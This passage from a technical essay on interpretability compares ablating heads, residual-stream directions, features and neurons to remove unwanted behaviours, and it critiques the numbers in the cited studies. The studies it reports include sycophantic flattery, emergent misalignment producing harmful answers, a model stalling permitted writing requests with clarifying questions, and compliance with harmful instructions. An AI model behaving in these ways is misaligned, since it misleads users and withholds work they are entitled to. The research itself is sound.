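The three Pythia results are therefore weak evidence about induction in particular. The GPT-2 results are more informative. In GPT-2 Small, the loss on the first, unpredictable block of random tokens rose only from 12.56 to 12.84, while the loss on the repeated block rose from 0.25 to 11.89. The model had stopped copying, since random tokens in general had become only slightly harder for it to predict.

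In two of these models we can compare cutting directions with removing a whole community of heads, and neither was better in both. In GPT-2 Small, removing the 30 heads reduced induction slightly more than cutting the two directions did, and added a third as much loss. In GPT-2 Large, removing the 184 heads also reduced induction more, but added nearly four times as much loss.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the directions. The head ablations kept each head's average output, whereas projection sets the stream to zero along the plane and so deletes the average as well. Later components may depend on that average. An engineer could keep it by replacing *x* with

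*x* − VVᵀ(*x* − *x̄*)

where *x̄* is the average stream vector. This might help most in Pythia-6.9B, where one direction in the plane nearly lines up with coordinates that hold unusually large values on ordinary text. In Pythia-2.8B, which suffered the highest cost, that overlap is small.

### Sufficient directions that may not be necessary

*Gotta Catch them all*, a sycophancy study by Jain, Yost and Abdullah, appears to support the opposite conclusion. It gave Google's Gemma-2-9B 948 situations with social pressure to agree, each under a neutral persona and three sycophantic ones (warm, ingratiating and conflict-avoidant). It then subtracted the neutral run's residual stream vector from each sycophantic run's, which cancels what the situation contributes, and extracted the main directions of these differences.

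Adding the average difference along eight such directions to neutral runs at layer 18 recovered 0.98 of the full behavioral shift for the ingratiating persona, 0.86 for the warm one and 0.40 for the conflict-avoidant one. Only the result for the ingratiating persona is reliable. Its standard deviation across situations was 0.34, compared with 2.3 for each of the other two. Their averages also rose to 1.21 and 1.53 when the experiment used four directions instead of eight.

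To test whether the directions are also necessary, the study projected them out of sycophantic runs and computed

necessity = (D_directions − D_random) / (D_layer − D_random)

Each D is the KL divergence, which measures how much the next-token probabilities changed. The three values come from removing the chosen directions, removing the same number of random ones, and zeroing the layer's full output. The highest score for any persona was 0.068, which the study describes as a sign that the model encodes sycophancy redundantly.

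The score compares an edit's effect with the effect of zeroing a whole layer's output, so a score under 7 percent does not mean that 93 percent of the sycophancy survived. Suppose a persona prompt moves the predictions by 0.5, zeroing the layer moves them by 10, and random directions have no effect. Completely erasing the persona's influence would then score only 5 percent.

The projection also covered only the last token at one layer. The persona prompt's earlier tokens kept their signal, so heads in later layers could copy it forward again. The evidence for redundancy in another of the study's tests was mixed. After ten directions were removed at layer 18, a classifier still recognized every neutral run, but it identified the three sycophantic personas with an average success rate of 0.33, no better than guessing among the three. The stream still contained something that marks a run as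 neutral, but most of what distinguishes one kind of sycophancy from another was gone.

A direction, like a head, can be sufficient without being necessary if another direction carries the same signal. Suppose the model flatters the user whenever its signals along two directions total at least 3, and the persona prompt puts 4 on each. Adding 4 along either direction in a neutral run produces flattery, but erasing only one in a sycophantic run leaves 4 on the other, which is still enough. An engineer has to erase both to stop the flattery, and adding signal along the first direction can't reveal the second.

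### Which heads act together

The same study removed pairs of attention heads under the warm persona and compared each pair's joint effect, again measured by KL divergence, with the sum of the two heads' separate effects.

| Heads removed (layer.head) | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 1.74 |
| 26.6 and 22.9 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 1.51 |
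| 26.6 and 22.3 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 1.43 |
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.24 |
| 22.9 and 18.5 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.28 |
| 22.3 and 18.5 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.16 |

The heads in each of the last three pairs more likely push the prediction in opposite directions than back each other up, so removing both cancels much of the change. *Gotta Catch them all* calls these pairs redundant and describes heads 22.10, 22.11 and 18.5 as mutually substitutable backups. Removing heads that back each other up should have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, as it did with the name movers and their backups. Here the joint effect is less than half the sum, so at least one head in each pair had a larger effect alone than the two had together. The table also covers only one of the three pairs that heads 22.10, 22.11 and 18.5 could form.

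Ratios above 1 also don't prove that there are backups, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change for small changes. Two heads that push a prediction equally far in the same direction would have separate effects of 1 each but a joint effect of 2² = 4, so the ratio would be 2 even without self-repair.

The effect of removing a larger group of heads is just as hard to predict from the heads' individual effects. Removing the six top-priority heads together had an effect of 0.006, while their individual effects sum to 0.032. Removing ten had an effect of 0.070, close to the sum of 0.072 and about twelve times the effect of removing six. This was still only 4.4 percent of the effect of zeroing the full layer.

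The ingratiating persona is the best case for cutting directions rather than components. Its signal is the most compact of the three personas', but none of the 96 heads tested was specific to it. By comparison, 26 heads mattered more to the warm persona than to the other two. If many general-purpose heads write a signal along a few directions, removing those heads would also disrupt their other functions. No one has tested whether erasing the directions at every layer would stop the ingratiation.

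### Directions behind other unwanted behaviors

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, projected a direction out of the residual stream at every layer of Llama-3.3-70B. The model sometimes answered mildly objectionable writing requests with clarifying questions instead of the requested text. The direction was the difference between the average residual stream vectors for requests that had drawn such questions and requests that had not. Adding or subtracting it at layer 40 moved the rate of this behavior to between 0 and 86 percent, compared with 40 percent in the unsteered model. Projecting it out at all 80 layers reduced the behavior from 21 to 9 of 50 requests, and from 23 to 5 in a second run with the two halves of the data exchanged. Projecting out a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23, so removing this one direction eliminated most of the behavior, but not all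 of it.

A removal test is informative only if the model shows the behavior beforehand. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports no change in 24 of 25 models after projecting out a "pain" direction, but the models had shown no distress on neutral prompts before the removal.

Two studies of emergent misalignment allow a rough comparison between cutting directions and cutting components. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on bad advice in one field makes it give harmful answers in unrelated ones. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) cut attention heads. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on three kinds of bad advice and found the direction that separated misaligned from aligned answers. They then copied each head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original and ranked the heads by how far this moved the residual stream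 toward that direction. Finally, they replaced the outputs of the top five heads in the fine-tuned model with those heads' outputs from the original.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | Five chosen heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained coherent, though the test used only nine prompts. The original model also provided a natural "off" value for each head, which ordinary ablation lacks. Engineers have such values only if the behavior came from fine-tuning and the earlier model is still available.

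In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) cut directions in a 14-billion-parameter version of the model. Nadaf had the model read identical answers after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, and took the main directions of the difference in its activations. Adding these directions to a model that had not been trained on the bad advice made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned. Projecting them out of a fine-tuned model removed only 36 percent of its misalignment.

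Timing made a large difference. When Nadaf kept the directions out of the stream throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior it was being trained on. The projection covered three of the 48 layers, so other layers may have rewritten the signal in the finished model. Removing the directions from the weight matrices that write to the stream worked less well. The same small push as before brought the misalignment back, and about 97 percent of the signal had formed again in the space the edit was supposed to clear.

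Replacing five heads removed 41 to 75 percent of the misalignment, and projection removed 36 percent. The models, prompts and replacement values all differ, so we can't tell from these numbers which unit is better. Haseeb and Tahir's method needed a direction to find its heads, which suggests that directions and heads work well together.

### Sparse features and single neurons

A sparse autoencoder provides a finer unit to cut. It is a separate network that learns to write each stream vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. Removing a feature subtracts only the amount that the autoencoder assigns to it. In the two-dimensional example, an autoencoder whose dictionary contains *u* and *v* would assign 2 to the topic and 5 to the insult. Removing the insult feature would leave (2, 0), which keeps the topic intact.

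This precision is a drawback if the dictionary splits the insult signal between two nearly identical features, because removing one leaves the other. Projecting out either one's direction would erase most of both. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that a model can adopt, reports that ablating a single feature rarely changed the behavior known to be tied to it. It therefore tested features by adding them, which shows that a feature is sufficient to produce a behavior but not that removing it would help block the behavior.

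Results on hallucination, the invention of false statements, are similarly limited. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes suppressing a feature that was active just before a model invented figures missing from its source documents, but the model still invented figures. Other features became active only during or after the false statement, too late to prevent it. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) could predict unfaithful summaries from the pattern of features in the prompt, but that pattern may not cause them. *HARP* (2025) removed a larger subspace, and the model replied that an invented place was not in its knowledge base, but this demonstration used only one question.

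Interventions on individual neurons have had broader effects. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell correct from hallucinated answers and kept the neurons whose activity pointed to hallucination, fewer than one in a thousand in each of six models. Scaling down these neurons' output generally made the models less likely to accept false premises, give in to mistaken users or follow harmful instructions. The neurons seem to promote compliance in general, so scaling them down might suit an engineer who wants to stop several related behaviors, but not one who wants to stop only hallucination.

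### Bottleneck or bypass

The residual stream can help or hinder a cut, depending on what the engineer removes. If the engineer removes an attention head, later heads can rebuild the lost signal from what remains in the stream, so the stream acts as a bypass. It becomes a bottleneck when the components behind a behavior all depend on the same few directions and the projection covers every layer and token. Induction in GPT-2 comes closest to this. The sycophancy experiment left most tokens and layers uncovered, so its low necessity scores don't rule out a bottleneck. The Llama experiment is better evidence of a second route, because some requests still drew clarifying questions even though the projection covered every layer.

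The kind of unit we cut can matter more than how we rank the units. In Li and Subramani's experiments, switching from heads and MLP layers to neurons had a far larger effect on how specific the damage was than switching the circuit-finding method did.

For induction, the rule for choosing what to cut mattered more than whether the cut removed heads or directions. In GPT-2 Small, well-chosen heads and well-chosen directions removed about the same amount of induction, but the plane of the two strongest position directions removed only 31.3 percent. A plane chosen by how much the stream varies along it removed 87.4 percent but added 7.0 nats, more than four times as much as the plane in the table. In Pythia-160M, cutting the two directions with the highest overall score, without comparing them with position signals, removed 46 percent instead of 95.8. That score is the closest thing here to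 a centrality measure, and it identified the right directions only when combined with knowledge of the behavior.

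## How much else does a cut break?

Network dismantling succeeds when the network stops working, but an engineer who blocks one behavior needs the rest of the model to keep working. The vaccination example makes this difference easy to overlook because a vaccinated person stops passing on the disease but still goes to work and talks to friends, so each removal disrupts little else. An ablated attention head, by contrast, stops doing everything it did, wanted or unwanted.

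A rule for doing the most damage with the fewest removals will therefore tend to pick parts that every ability relies on. Several research groups have deliberately searched for such parts.

### Neurons that the whole model depends on

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal would cripple each of 21 language models. They added random noise to the input vectors of a 30-token Wikipedia passage, repeated this 100 times, and ranked the neurons by the average change in their activations. They then set neurons to zero in that order until perplexity rose at least tenfold. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats, so a model that guesses uniformly among 100,000 tokens has a perplexity of 100,000.

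| Model | Neurons set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Added loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ | 47.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 × 10⁶ | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 17.74 | 1.58 × 10⁶ | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 | 2.6 |

The perplexity rise of up to 20 orders of magnitude in the paper's abstract was measured in Gemma-7B, not in the 72-billion-parameter model mentioned alongside it. The larger model's perplexity rose about 2,200-fold, and its scores on seven benchmarks, from coding to factual questions, still fell to zero. Gemma's perplexity is far above that of uniform guessing over its vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the damaged model must be assigning high probability to wrong tokens.

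The collapse is sudden. When Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for the capital of France, it gave "Paris" a probability of 74 percent with one critical neuron set to zero, 46 percent with two and 0.0005 percent with three. In three models of about this size, they zeroed up to 1,000 neurons chosen at random, by activation size or by gradient, and perplexity rose far less than it did with the critical neurons. Similarly, in a network with hubs, targeted attacks do much more damage than random failures. But the critical neurons were the same for every text of more than ten tokens, whatever its subject or language, so we can't use them to tell one behavior from another.

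In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found a similar weakness in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. Setting four neurons to zero, two near the start of its language model and two near the end, made its answers meaningless or empty. Zeroing four random neurons had a negligible effect. Each "neuron" here is one of the 4,096 coordinates of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, rather than one of the layer's hidden units. Setting it to zero therefore deletes the combined contribution of thousands of hidden units to that coordinate.

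InstructBLIP, a comparable model, collapsed only after losing between 1,000 and 14,400 such neurons, depending on the object in the images. It may be more robust than LLaVA, but part of the gap may come from the ranking method, because Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation alone and InstructBLIP's by activation multiplied by gradient.

Their experiments also include a much more selective cut. InstructBLIP passes image information to its language model through a module called the Q-Former. Setting 30 to 150 of the Q-Former's 9,216 neurons to zero made descriptions match the images about as poorly as random text would, but only doubled or tripled perplexity. The Q-Former resembles the bridge between two cliques because the designers gave images a single route into the language model, but toxicity has no such module. Even a bridge can be hard to cut. In LLaVA, the module in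 the same position had to lose 61 to 97 percent of its neurons before descriptions stopped matching the images.

In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) used four prompts to find what they call keystone neurons. The prompts covered general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual tasks. Within each weight matrix, the researchers selected the neurons that were among the most active on all four prompts, then set a growing share of these to zero until the model collapsed. The number of keystone neurons ranged from 22 in a small Llama model to 11,483 in a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and was usually less than 0.2 percent of the total. Five separate groups of prompts led to largely the same neurons.

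Removing the keystone neurons reduced scores on all four benchmarks to zero in every model with results in the paper's main comparison. Removing random sets of the same size usually did little harm, although one lowered Qwen3-8B's mathematics score from 94.2 to 63.8 percent. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ji and colleagues also replaced the keystone neurons' activations with their averages instead of zeros. The model collapsed just as completely, so the damage wasn't simply a side effect of using zeros.

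Qwen3-8B also shows that checking only the loss on ordinary text can miss severe damage. Removing its keystone neurons raised perplexity on web text only from 15.74 to 19.53, a loss increase of 0.22 nats. That is less than half the increase in GPT-2 Small after the removal of the 30 heads in its induction community, yet Qwen3-8B scored zero on all four benchmarks. One of them is a multiple-choice test on which guessing would get a quarter of the answers right, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

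### Does connectivity identify them?

Unlike these searches, Zheng and colleagues' experiment on well-connected neurons used a graph. Its nodes are the coordinates of the hidden state in a middle layer of a Qwen2.5 model, and each edge is the correlation between two coordinates over the tokens of a text. They set the 1 percent of nodes with the highest degree to zero and tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects.

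Removing the hubs lowered accuracy by 45.4 percent in the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and by 69.8 percent in the largest, with 14 billion. Removing random nodes lowered it by less than 1 percent. Removing the most active 1 percent of nodes lowered it by at least 20 percent, but did less harm than removing the hubs in all five models, so degree reflects something about a node's importance that activation size misses.

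It is less clear that this something was topology. Suppose a node's degree is the sum of its correlations with all nodes. Then

Σⱼ ρ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) = ρ(*x*ᵢ, *T*) × σ

where ρ is the correlation, *T* is the sum of all the coordinates after scaling each to the same variance, and σ is the standard deviation of *T*. Since σ is the same for every node, ranking by degree is the same as ranking by how closely each coordinate follows the total. We could calculate that without drawing a graph, and it involves no paths or bottlenecks. (The equation no longer holds exactly if we ignore the signs of the correlations or drop the weak ones.) To find out whether the connections matter beyond this, researchers would need to compare hubs with other coordinates that follow the total equally closely.

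The hubs also hardly change with the text. Of the 50 best-connected nodes in the average graph, nearly 40 were hubs in every text that Zheng and colleagues examined. Choosing hubs to cut would therefore give much the same list for toxicity as for arithmetic.

The ranking is more useful for finding nodes that can be removed without much loss of accuracy. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the least connected 10 percent of nodes lowered accuracy by 2.86 percent. With the least connected 25 percent removed, the model still answered more than 51 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 30 percent when Zheng and colleagues chose the nodes with Wanda, a standard pruning method.

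Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, ranked attention heads by how they share information. Two sources are redundant if either one alone provides the information, and synergistic if both are needed. For example, we have to see both of two tossed coins to know whether they match. They recorded the size of each head's output over 100 generated tokens, estimated the redundancy and synergy of every pair of heads, and ranked each head by its average synergy relative to its redundancy.

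Removing heads in order of synergy changed the models' output more than removing them in random order. On a competition mathematics test, adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads lowered accuracy the most, and adding it to the most redundant heads lowered it the least. Part of this difference may come from depth, because the most synergistic heads were in the middle layers.

An engineer could use such a ranking to decide which heads to leave alone, but the redundant heads aren't necessarily good targets. If removing them does little harm because other heads provide the same information, an unwanted behavior that uses that information is likely to survive too.

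### Looking for a narrower cut

Li and Subramani chose attention heads and MLP layers by their role in a single task, but removing them still caused this general damage. Ablating a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task only slightly more than ablating other tasks' circuits did.

The overlap between the circuits explains why. Each circuit consists of the components that scored in the top 10 percent on at least half of 1,000 prompts. With one scoring method, the circuits of two different tasks shared 56 percent of their combined components on average. Circuits that two scoring methods found for the same task shared only 23 percent. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were MLP layers, each containing thousands of neurons.

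Sparing the shared components made the cut selective for only one of the six tasks, addition. When Li and Subramani removed only the components exclusive to addition, the models lost 95 percent of their accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other five tasks. For the other tasks, removing the exclusive components harmed unrelated abilities about as much as the intended one, or more.

Circuits of single neurons were far more specific but much less consistent. The shared circuit included only about 4 percent of the neurons that mattered on a typical prompt, compared with 78 or 89 percent, depending on the method, for heads and MLP layers. Removing the few shared neurons still seriously hurt performance on most tasks, but accuracy on the Mary and John task didn't change.

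A graph can help find such narrow groups if it corrects for hubs. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million texts and used gradients to estimate which five MLP neurons in each layer most affected each prediction. They linked two neurons if both appeared in the resulting lists for the same text much more often than their separate frequencies would predict. Without this correction, neurons that appear in many lists would have strong links to almost all the others. After dividing the graph into communities, they also removed 17 neurons that were important for more than a fifth of the texts. Dismantling by degree would probably remove neurons like these first.

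One community of six neurons in six layers makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model predicts "essential", but without these neurons it predicts "crucial". Removing them greatly changed most predictions after "an", with a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons changed most predictions very little.

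The community of six neurons passed the study's tests on 20,339 texts, 99.7 percent of which ended in the article "an". This suggests a very narrow function, but the count doesn't fully measure collateral damage. To pass, the community had to be both necessary and sufficient for the prediction, so the count leaves out texts where removing the neurons did harm but keeping them was not enough. Shilov and colleagues also tested a community only on texts where at least one of its neurons had already been listed as important.

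The six neurons are largely redundant. In a test with nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers already set to zero, removing any one of the six left the divergence at 0.06 to 0.07. Removing two particular neurons raised it to 0.65, removing a third as well raised it to 2.20, and removing all six raised it to 4.56. Even a narrow target may therefore require removing several neurons together. By contrast, in a community that copies words from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

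Many behaviors may have no such community. On 10.3 percent of new texts, at least one community explained part of the prediction, compared with 3 percent for a random baseline. Most of the communities dealt with common phrases, particular words, word endings or formatting, and the study doesn't report one for toxicity or deception.

### Putting a price on each removal

Network science has its own version of the collateral damage problem. Ren, Gleinig and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized Network Dismantling*, give every node *i* a removal cost *w*ᵢ and look for the set *S* that solves

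minimize Σ *w*ᵢ over the nodes in *S*, so that no remaining piece exceeds the chosen size

If every cost is 1, this is ordinary dismantling. The costs could instead reflect the price of protecting a computer or the number of passengers who use an airport.

The method looks for a way to split the network into two roughly equal sides so that the edges between them have a low total weight. Each of these edges has weight *w*ᵢ + *w*ⱼ − 1, where *w*ᵢ and *w*ⱼ are the weights given to removing the nodes at its ends. When a node's weight is its degree, the edge's weight is the number of edges lost if both nodes are removed, counting the edge between them once. The best split is too hard to find exactly, so the method lets each node take any number, instead of only +1 or −1 for its side. The best solution is then an eigenvector of a matrix built from the edge weights, and the sign of each entry assigns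 the node to a side. The method then picks a set of nodes with low total weight that touches every edge between the sides, and repeats the process within each side.

In the network of two cliques joined by a bridge node, the best split cuts only the edge between the bridge and one of the gateways. Removing either of those nodes would cut that edge, and the method removes the bridge because it has the lower degree (2, compared with 5 for the gateway).

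The ranking of dismantling methods can reverse when we count the edges or traffic lost instead of the nodes removed. On an online social network, Min-Sum shrank the giant component to 80 percent of its original size by removing only 5 percent of the nodes, but those nodes were hubs with 40 percent of the edges. Removing the same number of edges by deleting random nodes shrank the giant component to about 75 percent, and Ren and colleagues' method shrank it to 62 percent. Their method reached 80 percent by removing only half as many edges as Min-Sum. On the world's airport network, closing airports that handle 6 percent of passengers broke up the network as much as closing the airports Min-Sum chose, which handle 25 percent.

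For a transformer, the corresponding problem is

minimize *D*(*S*), so that *B*(*S*) ≤ *b*

where *B*(*S*) is the share of the unwanted behavior that remains after ablating the set *S*, *b* is the share that the engineer will tolerate, and *D*(*S*) is the collateral damage, such as the added loss on ordinary text. The size of the largest connected piece no longer appears, because the engineer measures the behavior directly.

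Ren and colleagues' method would apply if *D*(*S*) were a sum of fixed prices, one per component, and if a cut in the graph reliably stopped the behavior. The price of a component *i* is really

*D*(*S* with *i* added) − *D*(*S*)

which depends on what the engineer has already removed. Qin and colleagues measured an extreme case when they set every combination of four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B to zero.

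| Neurons set to zero | Perplexity | Added loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 0 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 0.01–0.03 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 0.06–0.09 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 0.24–0.33 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 11.4 |

Removing the least damaging of the four neurons adds 0.011 nats of damage if it is removed first and 11.1 nats if it is removed last. Removing all four does 11.4 nats of damage in total. Adding up their separate effects predicts only 0.09 nats, and correcting this sum for the measured interaction of every pair raises the prediction to only 0.27, so an engineer could not predict the collapse from measurements of single neurons and pairs.

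Interactions are usually milder than this. In GPT-2 Small, removing the whole induction community at once increased loss on ordinary text by about 1.5 times the sum of the increases from removing its parts separately.

Making one cut can also reduce the damage done by another. If one component raises the logit of every comma by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing either one spoils the punctuation, but removing both leaves it unchanged. Ren and colleagues' example has a mild version of this, because deleting a node's neighbor lowers the node's degree and therefore the penalty for removing it.

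Assuming that removing a component always does the same amount of damage can therefore lead to the wrong cut. Suppose an engineer can stop a behavior by removing either components A and B or component C alone. Removing A or B by itself adds 0.1 to the loss, and removing C adds 0.5, so A and B look like the better choice, with a total of 0.2. But if A and B also back each other up for grammar, removing both might add 2, and C would be the right choice.

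Backups for a behavior often have other functions too. Chen, Cao and colleagues, in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, describe separate sets of neurons that store the same fact but also help to store different other facts. To erase the shared fact, an engineer would have to remove every set, and each removal could damage different knowledge.

A learned mask like the one in Li and colleagues' toxicity experiment doesn't need a fixed damage score for each part of the model, because its objective measures the loss on ordinary text with the whole current cut in place. But the average loss can barely change even when a cut destroys a rare ability. If an ability matters for one token in 10,000 and losing it adds 5 nats there, the average rises by only 0.0005 nats. It would be safer to test several abilities separately and let *D*(*S*) be the largest proportional drop among them, so that good results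 on most abilities can't offset the loss of one.

The best cut also depends on how much of the behavior the engineer will tolerate. In GPT-2 Small, removing the five induction heads eliminated most of the induction and did little other damage. Removing the rest of their community as well eliminated most of the remaining induction, but did more than eight times as much damage per percentage point of induction removed.
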